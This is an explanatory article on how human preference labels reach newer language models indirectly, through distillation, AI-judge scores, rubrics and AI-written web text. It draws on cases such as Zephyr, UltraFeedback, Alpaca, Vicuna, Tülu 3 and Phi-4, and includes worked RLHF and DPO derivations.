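# Hidden human feedback: AI-feedback training that draws on other developers' models

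## What is hidden human feedback?

Hidden human feedback is human judgement that reaches an AI model through another developer's model. Suppose a company pays people to rank the answers of its chatbot, model A, and trains A to give the kind of answer they ranked highly. A second company then has model A grade the answers of its own chatbot, model B, and trains B towards high grades. The second company reports that it used no human labels, which is true of its own work, but people's rankings had already shaped the model that gave the grades.

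Papers published in 2023 document each step in a real chain of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how human trainers ranked the model's outputs from best to worst, and how OpenAI then trained GPT-4 towards the answers that such trainers tend to prefer. A few months later, in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to score 255,864 answers that a pool of 17 models had written to 63,967 instructions. In *Zephyr*, a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a small chatbot on preferences derived from those scores and wrote that the result "requires no human annotation". A table in the same paper lists GPT-4's training method as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

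Whether Hugging Face made a chatbot without human feedback depends on what "without human feedback" means, and settling that requires knowing roughly how companies train chatbots.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a **base model**, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Such a model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that it may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text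 about the governor of Florida, executive orders and plant-breeding treaties.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is the usual next step. The developer continues the same next-word training on example questions with good answers, so that the model learns to follow a question with an answer. People can write the examples, which is slow and expensive, or another model can.

**Human preference data** record which of two or more answers people judged better, or how people scored them. In the best-known early case, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired 40 contractors. They ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, a separate set from the roughly 13,000 used in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

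Nobody can pay a contractor to read every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer uses the rankings to train a stand-in. This is the **reward model**, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The developer adjusts it until the numbers fit the recorded choices, under the assumption that

probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

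If two answers have equal rewards, people are expected to pick each one 50% of the time. If answer 1's reward is higher by 2, they are expected to pick it about 88% of the time. Only differences between rewards matter here, because the choices don't show how good an answer is on an absolute scale.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score highly. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts at this stage, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. The labellers preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers,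 rather than any broader notion of human values.

RLHF seems to affect mainly a model's manner and its judgement about what to say. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from the base model. RLHF had a large effect on behaviour, though. For example, contractors could steer the model towards refusing certain requests by rewarding refusals.

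**AI feedback** (also called RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is the same kind of training, but an AI model, called an AI judge, compares or scores the answers. Its obvious attraction is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labelling the 340,025 pairs of answers that UltraFeedback yields would cost about $340,000 by hand and under $3,400 by machine. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI labels are consistent but all share whatever bias the judge has. He also expects that projects which start with AI feedback will tend to add human data as they grow, and he reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

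**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the older technical sense, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, typically so that a small network could imitate a big one. Outsiders can't access the internals of a model like GPT-4, so they prompt it and train on the text it returns. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim widened from copying outputs to acquiring the teacher's reasoning patterns and "preference alignment". The teacher's output can be an answer, a chain of reasoning or a judgement, so training on AI feedback from a stronger model is a form of distillation.

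Zephyr used two of these. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Mistral 7B, on dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the odds of the winning answer relative to the losing one without training a separate reward model. OpenAI's models therefore supplied both the example dialogues and the scores used to choose the winning answers.

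### Three things that "no human feedback" can mean

The modest claim is that this developer bought no preference labels for this model. That is true of Zephyr and of many research projects, since using a large model to judge a smaller one's answers is now an ordinary technique. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) devotes a section to it. Researchers who work this way don't always want readers to conclude much from the claim. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses a large language model for annotation to make experiments scalable and easy to reproduce, but states that the goal is not to fully replace human preference.

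A much stronger claim is that no human preference data entered anywhere upstream, meaning anywhere in the chain of models and data from which the new model came. Zephyr fails this one at GPT-4, and fails it again at GPT-3.5-turbo, which the Zephyr paper also lists as trained with RLHF. To meet it, a developer would need a judge with no human preference labels in its own history, or a training signal that involves no judge. The second exists for some tasks. With a verifiable reward, a program checks the answer against a known result or runs the code against a test, and nobody's taste comes into it at that step. (The model may still have learned from another company's chatbot at some earlier step, which is why one has to ask about the whole chain.)

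The third reading, that no human influenced the model at all, is never true. Every language model ultimately learns its English from human writing. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4's base model on internet text and data licensed from third parties. People also choose the prompts, write the judge's instructions and look over the results. Even Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method in which a model judges answers against a list of principles, starts from principles that people wrote. Cui and colleagues wrote a principle by hand for each quality they cared about before asking GPT-4 for ten more like it, and they gave GPT-4 detailed guidance on what each score from 1 to 5 should mean. The Zephyr team gave human feedback in the everyday sense, though nobody recorded a preference label. They noticed that an early version prefaced its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences",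 even when someone asked how to clean a car, and they filtered the training dialogues to remove the habit.

The absolute reading doesn't distinguish one developer from another, so the open question is about the other two readings. The research literature tends to conflate them because it classifies methods by their last step. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) has a heading for alignment "without Human Preference Labels" that includes methods in which a language model writes the labels. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, lists human-labelled, distilled and synthetic datasets as separate kinds. This is a sensible way to classify datasets, but it will mislead anyone who takes "distilled" to mean free of human labels. The loosest classification is in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), where the section "Alignment without RLHF" includes RAFT.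 RAFT doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it ranks a model's answers with a reward model trained on human preference data and then fine-tunes the model on the best of them.

### Direct and inherited feedback

**Direct human feedback** is preference labels that a developer collects or buys for its own model. **Inherited human feedback** is preference labels that people gave for an earlier model, whose outputs or judgements are then used to train a new one. For example, OpenAI used direct feedback for GPT-4, while Zephyr was trained with inherited feedback.

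The idea appears in earlier work, though it has lacked a settled name. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes how fine-tuning on example answers can substitute for RLHF by "leveraging another model's alignment with RLHF". In its example, a developer has GPT-4 generate the training set and never applies RLHF directly.

Real projects are messier than the two terms suggest. For GPT-4, OpenAI used feedback from people and also had GPT-4 itself judge answers against human-written rubrics, to reward the right kind of refusal. Cui and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on GPT-4's scores only, and another on those scores plus three public preference datasets, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On four sets of human-labelled comparisons, the second version picked the answer people preferred 71.0% of the time on average, against 66.8% for the first. Three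 of the four test sets came from the same sources as the added data, which may explain some of the gap. The labels in those public datasets fit neither definition neatly. They are human preferences that somebody else collected, as with inherited feedback, but they came directly as labels instead of through a model. A developer can use either these labels or inherited feedback and truthfully say that it hired no annotators.

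### Hidden does not mean concealed

"Hidden" means that the human labels are behind another model, not that the developer is accused of concealing them. In some cases the developer publishes everything. Tunstall and colleagues, for example, name GPT-4 as the judge, cite the dataset and released their code. To find the human labels, a reader has to look past the phrase "no human annotation" and know how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

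Other cases go unreported. Developers often publish little about their training data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, gives no details of dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. An outsider can't tell from such a report whether the developer trained the model on a rival's outputs.

A developer could also inherit preferences from another company's model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, without knowing it. People paste chatbot replies into web pages, and a company that gathers web text for a new base model will pick some of them up. Merging public datasets can also erase the record of which model wrote which answer. The dispute over whether the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs is hard to settle partly because deliberate and accidental use can leave similar traces.

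### Why it matters who labelled what

Hidden human feedback matters because it bears on an argument called here the contingency inference. Some developers train their assistants on human preference labels, others report doing without them, and both end up with working models. According to this argument, if developers differ in a training choice and all get working models, the choice was not forced, so human labelling is optional.

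Taken at face value, Zephyr suggests that a developer can train a good chatbot without paying for human labels. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a chatbot's answers out of ten. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with a large amount of purchased human feedback, scored 6.86. However, GPT-4 also supplied the preferences that Zephyr learned from, so its marks may have favored Zephyr.

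Inherited feedback threatens the inference because the two developers may not have differed in the way the argument needs. Human preference labels contributed to both models. Meta bought its own, while Hugging Face benefited indirectly, some months later, from OpenAI's. If this is generally true, developers differ in who pays the annotators and when, and these differences provide no example of a developer doing without annotators.

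## How do another developer's outputs carry human preferences?

Zephyr's developers bought no preference labels, so OpenAI's annotators could have influenced Zephyr only through the outputs of OpenAI's models. A developer can draw on another company's model in five ways: imitating its answers, using its comparisons as preference labels, using its scores as the reward, imitating its written reasoning, and pretraining on web pages that contain its answers. Imitating a model's chat replies can pass on much of what annotators taught it, though imitating its algebra solutions may pass on hardly any.

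### Imitating answers

The developer runs SFT on answers that the teacher wrote, so it receives no labels or scores. The answers still carry human preferences, because RLHF shaped how the teacher writes.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model writes answer y to prompt x. RLHF starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual goal, which is to find the model π that maximises the average of

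r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over many prompts and over the model's own answers to them. Here r(x,y) is the reward. The remainder is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could settle on a single high-scoring answer or drift into kinds of text where the reward model's scores mean little.

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That can only happen if the expression above has the same value for every answer to a given prompt, and solving for π then gives

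π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one divides by a constant for each prompt, Z(x), so that they sum to 1. In other words, RLHF takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

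Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out in any comparison between two answers. The left-hand side contains only the two models. Anyone who has both can therefore work out how the reward ranked any two answers without seeing the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation, the method used to train Zephyr, on this identity.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one friendly, and the reference model writes each of them half the time. Annotators tend to prefer the friendly one, and the reward model scores it higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the odds on the friendly answer become e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so the tuned model writes it 88% of the time. Under the formula for human choices given earlier, people would pick it only about 73% of the time, so the tuned model favors it more strongly than the annotators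 do. The two rates would match at β = 1, and a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty, exaggerates the annotators' preference.

Now another company fine-tunes a student on the tuned model's answers. The SFT loss, as Patel derives it, adds up −log of the probability that the student gives to each token of the example answer. If the student writes the friendly answer with probability q, its average loss on this prompt is

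−0.88·log q − 0.12·log(1 − q)

and this is smallest at q = 0.88. The student ends up with the same preference as the teacher, at the same strength, and its training data contained no label. What it wrote before fine-tuning makes no difference, so long as it fits the samples well.

Training on another developer's outputs can pass on anything that annotators rewarded, including length, tone, how much to hedge and when to refuse. It can also pass on the example answers that people wrote for the teacher's own SFT stage, because the reference model learned from them. The copying may sometimes be close to literal. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes how prompting a model with chat formatting produces text that resembles the model's own post-training examples.

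A developer with access to the teacher's token probabilities can use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the log-ratio of teacher to reference model as the reward and β equal to 1. However, the paper notes that getting a large model's full probabilities is often expensive or infeasible, which is why distillation usually means SFT on the teacher's text.

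### Real teachers and real students

The derivation assumes that the teacher is exactly optimal, which no real teacher is. Developers stop training early, use reward models that only approximate the labels, and often add further rounds of training. The identity still holds in a sense, since one can treat any tuned model as the optimum for some reward. But that reward combines the effects of everything done to the model after the reference point, including the annotators' preferences, the reward model's mistakes, and any later training.

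If the teacher were optimal, distillation would be a close substitute for the original training. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, a 2026 paper, analyzes this case for a student that starts as a copy of the teacher's reference model. The student's first distillation step has the same direction as a reinforcement learning step on the reward, though its size can differ.

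Imitation also copies the reference model, because the optimum is a product of π_ref and the reward factor, and the samples reflect both. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a small mathematics model, from before and after reinforcement learning, to teach a larger one. The larger model began at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with its teacher's 51.3%. It fell to roughly 50% when trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but rose to 63.1% when the reward was the log-ratio between the two versions of the small model. The log-ratio contained the useful part of the teacher's training, while imitating the whole teacher also passed on the small model's weaknesses.

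This method requires both versions of the teacher. Feng and colleagues note that even with both, one can't recover β or the original scale of the reward. A company that buys answers from GPT-4 has only samples from the tuned version. Those samples reflect the annotators' preferences along with GPT-4's other writing habits, and the buyer can't tell which habits came from annotators and which from pretraining.

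The student must also fit the teacher well. One answer per prompt is weak evidence of an 88% tendency, so the student has to learn it from many similar prompts. The sampling method also matters, because if the developer always takes the teacher's most likely answer, the student in the example is trained only on the friendly answer and learns a stronger preference than the teacher has.

Finally, the derivation covers only the prompts that somebody sent. A developer who collects only programming answers gets few examples of GPT-4 declining a medical question. The student model may still learn some of how GPT-4 handles such questions, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

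### Using comparisons as preference labels

A developer can also show the teacher two answers and ask which is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The prompt contains instructions, a text, two candidate answers and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They take the probabilities that PaLM 2 continues with "1" or with "2" and rescale them to sum to 1. The resulting numbers, such as 0.6 and 0.4, are the label for that pair. They then train a reward model to reproduce the labels, and train the assistant on the reward model's scores, as in RLHF.

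What the reward model learns depends on how one reads the labels. The standard reading is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the proper name of the earlier formula for human choices. For an AI judge, the scores in the formula are the ones that would explain the judge's verdicts. It is useful to split them into two parts:

judge's score = people's score + b

Here b is the judge's systematic bias, the consistent difference between its preferences and people's. Suppose people rate two answers as equally good, but b is higher by 1 for the longer one. The judge then picks the longer answer 73% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer higher by 1. If the student was equally likely to write either answer before RLHF, training with β = 0.5 makes it write the longer one 88% of the time. Because people had no preference between the two answers, this shift comes entirely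 from the judge.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove a judge's bias, because the reward model then estimates the judge's biased score more precisely. Random errors are less harmful. If a judge sometimes reverses its verdict, and does so equally often whichever answer is better, the win rates move towards 50% but the same answer stays ahead.

Developers can remove some biases by changing how they ask. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, this position bias is strongest when the two answers are of similar quality, as one would expect from the Bradley-Terry model. If being shown first adds 1 to an answer's score, the first of two equally good answers wins 73% of the time, and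 averaging over both orders gives the correct 50%. An answer that is better by 4 wins 99% of the time when shown first and 95% when shown second, so the order hardly matters.

Length bias is harder to deal with, since a long answer is long wherever it appears in the prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which evaluated ways to reduce judges' biases, found that verbosity bias varies by model family, and that a fix tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's. How strongly a student model favors long answers may therefore depend on which company's model graded it. Polling several judges removes only the biases that they don't share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that a majority vote of five judges passed on the same blind spot as a single judge did, because most of them doubted the same kind of correct answer.

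It is less clear how much of the judge's score comes from human preference data. The RLHF identity covers what a tuned model writes, but GPT-4's verdicts on two answers needn't match the preferences in its own writing. Its RLHF training probably shaped its verdicts to some extent, but so did pretraining, since the web contains many reviews and assessments of people's work. The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. One of the prompts that Lee and colleagues tried resembled the detailed guidelines that companies give to human annotators, and some versions included hand-picked worked examples. Their judge had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. So a judge's comparisons can be useful even if it was trained without RLHF, although one would still need to know where its instruction-tuning data came from.

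### Using scores as the reward

The judge can score each answer while the student trains, which removes the need to fit a reward model. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to rate an answer from 1 to 10. They averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability PaLM 2 gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that gives 60% to "8" and 40% to "7" yields 7.6 before rescaling. The reward comes directly from the judge with this method, so it includes the judge's biases.

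A rubric breaks the score into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini write them for a similar number of science prompts. Each rubric has between 7 and 20 items. During training, the student (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model) writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the rubric. In one version the reward is

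r(x,y) = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ(x,y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall such as misinformation.

These numbers are value judgements. In a rubric with one criterion of each type, an answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three also scores 0.66. Some doctors would surely object to that tie, but training on this reward would not teach a student to favor either answer. The student learns a human preference, that of the researchers, even though no annotator ranked anything.

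The other judgements come from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o or o3-mini decides what belongs in the rubric, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether an answer meets each criterion, which can be hard to settle for one like "explains the risk clearly". Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which GPT-4o-mini reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and it depends more on GPT-4o-mini's preferences because the model weighs the criteria itself.

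The models that wrote the rubrics had reference answers to work from, and these can carry expert judgement. Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of these answers by scoring students on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. A student trained with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers scored 32.0%. With reference answers the score was 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics that people wrote. A student trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. On this test, rubrics that models wrote from reference answers could replace human ones with no obvious loss in score. We can't tell from the scores whether the models' standards for a good medical answer came from RLHF or from the medical text in their pretraining data.

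Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of the same formula, with a single criterion that a program can check.

### Imitating reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The developer collects traces from the teacher, can discard those that reach a wrong result, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This is also imitation, and the same derivation applies, but r may be a different kind of reward. Yang and colleagues note that the reward in reinforcement learning can come from either a reward model trained on preference data or a fixed rule that checks the outcome.

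Suppose the teacher learned only from a checker that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The log-ratio then reflects correctness rather than anyone's taste. With β = 0.5, this training multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by 7.4, and a student that imitates the teacher picks up this shift. Feng and colleagues transferred reinforcement learning of this type, so their student acquired a push towards correct mathematics, with no obvious element of human preference.

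The checker gives all correct traces the same reward, however, so their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the reference model. If that model had already gone through RLHF, any preferences it acquired there remain. Filtering out wrong answers doesn't remove them either. Suppose a teacher can write two correct solutions to a problem, one terse and one with a friendly explanation, and earlier RLHF made the friendly one 7.4 times as likely. A correctness filter keeps both, so 88% of the remaining examples are the friendly one.

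How much human preference a reasoning trace carries presumably depends on its subject. In an algebra problem, the mathematics determines most of the text and leaves little room for taste beyond layout and tone. A trace about whether to answer a question on drug doses may consider what is appropriate to say and to whom, which is the kind of judgment annotators rate. A developer that copied only verified mathematics and code from Claude could gain a lot of skill and inherit few human preferences, but it would probably inherit many more if it also copied Claude's reasoning about advice, politics or refusals.

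### Pretraining on web pages that contain AI-written answers

Finally, a developer can inherit preferences without querying the teacher model, through chatbot answers on the web pages it gathers for pretraining. Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, so pretraining on a teacher's answers can teach a model whatever SFT on them can, although the answers make up a much smaller share of the pretraining data.

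Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It is 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, so a developer that favours well-connected sites would collect less of this text.

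The earlier example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose 24% of the relevant pages come from the tuned model, which gives the friendly answer 88% of the time, and the rest come from human authors, who give it 50% of the time. A base model that fits this mixture well gives the friendly answer about 59% of the time. If the page looks like a chatbot conversation, though, a chatbot is more likely to have written it, so the figure moves towards 88%. A developer that then turns the base model into an assistant starts from this higher rate.

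These assumptions are generous. The 24% counts whole pages, even if an AI model edited only part of the text, and the models involved will have had varying amounts of preference training. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones, but they measured web pages and didn't train any models on them. People also choose which chatbot answers to publish, presumably the ones they like, which adds human selection that no company paid for. DeepSeek has acknowledged that pages in its own pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models.

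A base model can also learn a good deal about being helpful from people who never worked as annotators, so not every sign of a helpful assistant in it is inherited in this way. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 study, found a direction in the internal activity of two chat models that corresponds to their assistant character, and then pushed the matching base models along it. The base models began to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The study suggests that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters already present in the base model, and that the idea of being an AI is added later, in post-training.

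## Which published training recipes used GPT or Claude outputs?

Many developers have disclosed which commercial model's outputs they used, how much data they took from it and what they did with the data. Finding out how OpenAI or Anthropic trained that particular version of the model can take some research.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

In early 2023, the cheapest way to get a chatbot was to train one on another model's outputs. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 instructions with answers, which people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. The team showed these examples to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI sold access to, and had it write more instructions and answer them, producing 52,000 examples for under $500. They then ran SFT on the smallest version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, which took three hours and cost less than $100.

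Five members of the Alpaca team blindly compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, the model whose outputs it was trained on, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The test prompts were everyday requests, such as help with emails and social media posts, and the team cautioned that the evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974. Still, for about $600, the team had produced a fair imitation of a model that OpenAI had needed paid annotators to make.

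Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how a team from several universities collected about 70,000 of these conversations, filtered out some poor ones and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the rest for around $300. The team computed the training loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to write ChatGPT's replies but not the users' messages. Users had chosen which conversations to post, which presumably favoured replies they found useful or funny.

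GPT-4 then graded Vicuna and several other chatbots on 80 questions. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", and it has the same weakness as Zephyr's MT-Bench score, because an OpenAI model was grading an imitation of another OpenAI model.

Neither team used preference labels or a reward model. Classifying methods by their last step would put both teams' methods under supervised fine-tuning and count them as using no human feedback.

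### How OpenAI had trained their teachers

OpenAI's (2022) announcement of ChatGPT clearly describes the human role in its training. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies to real conversations. OpenAI used these rankings for several rounds of RLHF.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's wordiness partly to the people who ranked its answers, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". LMSYS later found that Vicuna gave more detailed and better structured answers than Alpaca. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers, like text-davinci-003's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. Vicuna seems to have learned how long an answer should be from ChatGPT, and Alpaca from text-davinci-003, so Vicuna's answer length partly reflects the preferences of OpenAI's trainers.

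OpenAI's index of models for researchers listed text-davinci-003 as trained with RLHF. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, describes the same method in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and says that it provided the human feedback.

OpenAI used only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, on the previous model, text-davinci-002, though many researchers assumed otherwise for months. The fine-tuning examples were answers written by people and model outputs that labellers had scored highly. Those scores are also human preference data, so a model trained on text-davinci-002's outputs would also have inherited people's preferences, even without reinforcement learning at any stage.

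OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, "trained with humans in the loop", the default on its API in January 2022, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). By 2023, a researcher using OpenAI's service who wanted a teacher model trained without human feedback would have had to choose an older base model deliberately.

### From copied answers to copied judgements

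Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. UltraFeedback, released later in 2023, provided GPT-4's scores of other models' responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The 17 models whose answers GPT-4 scored for this dataset included Alpaca and a larger Vicuna, and about 20,000 of the instructions came from ShareGPT. OpenAI's annotators therefore influenced Zephyr through more than GPT-4's scores and the roughly 200,000 GPT-3.5-turbo dialogues it trained on from a collection called UltraChat. Some of the answers Zephyr learned to prefer also came from models that imitated OpenAI's.

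Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied the same idea on a larger scale. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 examples. GPT-4o wrote the solutions to a large set of synthetic maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to about 35,000 Python problems. Another 100,000 examples were real conversations between users and GPT-4 from WildChat, a dataset whose creators offered free access to the chatbot in return for permission to publish the conversations. People wrote some of the rest, including about 7,000 conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant.

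For the preference stage, the Tülu team collected answers from several models, including their own, and asked GPT-4o to rate them on the same four qualities as UltraFeedback. This produced roughly 270,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last stage used verifiable rewards for maths answers and for following precise instructions, such as a word limit. Tülu 3 thus combines nearly every route, and its developers published the data for each.

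OpenAI has said less about GPT-4o's training than about ChatGPT's. In GPT-4o's system card, it mentions aligning the model to human preferences after pretraining, but doesn't explain who supplied the preferences or how many there were. In the model card for the Claude 3 family, Anthropic refers to human feedback data it used to fine-tune Claude. Tülu 3 was therefore trained on outputs from models that had themselves learned from human feedback, but these documents don't show how strongly that feedback shaped GPT-4o's ratings or the Python code Claude wrote.

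Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, used a teacher earlier in training. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) write that synthetic text made up about 40% of the pretraining mixture. They built some 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, with about 400 billion tokens in all, much of it exercises and worked reasoning. They name GPT-4 as the teacher from which earlier Phi models had largely distilled their abilities, and report that Phi-4 beat it on science and mathematics questions. A model that only imitated GPT-4 couldn't easily do that, so selecting and checking the data must have added something.

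Phi-4's preference training drew on OpenAI's models more directly. In one stage, Microsoft collected about 850,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, and GPT-4o judged them on accuracy, style and detail. Accuracy often has little to do with taste, but style and detail are the kind of qualities OpenAI's trainers had been rewarding since 2022. In another stage, Microsoft used pairs that differed at a single important token and checked the final answer to decide which token was better, so the same recipe also included a signal that involved hardly any human preference.

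### Recipes with open teachers

By 2025 developers had good alternatives to GPT and Claude, because Chinese companies had released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two well-documented recipes from that year rely heavily on these models, but their documentation doesn't show that they were free of influence from OpenAI's annotators.

*SmolLM3* (2025) describes how Hugging Face trained its 3-billion-parameter model of the same name. One stage used 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, including traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The supervised fine-tuning stage used 1.8 billion tokens, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote reasoning examples where existing datasets had too few. Preference training required pairs of answers for two modes. For the mode with visible reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B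 wrote the rejected ones. For the mode without it, Hugging Face reused the preference data from Tülu 3, so SmolLM3 was also trained on preferences based on GPT-4o's ratings.

The second is Olmo 3, which Ai2 released with its training data in November 2025. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces mainly from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preference pairs again contrasted responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B. For the version that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 added pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

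Pairing a large model with a small one removes the judge altogether. The developer simply assumes that the large model's answer is better. What a student learns from such pairs follows from a short calculation. Let p_L(y) and p_S(y) be the probabilities that the large and small models write answer y. Given two answers, one from each model, the odds that the large model wrote the first and the small model wrote the second are

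p_L(y₁)·p_S(y₂) / [p_L(y₂)·p_S(y₁)]

These are the same odds that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the reward

r(y) = log[p_L(y) / p_S(y)]

The pairs therefore reward whatever the large model does more often than the small one, and behaviors equally common in both have no net effect. In the earlier example of a friendly and a plain answer, suppose the large model gives the friendly one 88% of the time and the small model 80%. When a pair contains one friendly and one plain answer, the friendly answer wins 65% of the time. If both models gave the friendly answer 88% of the time, it would win half of these pairs, and the student would learn nothing about friendliness from them.

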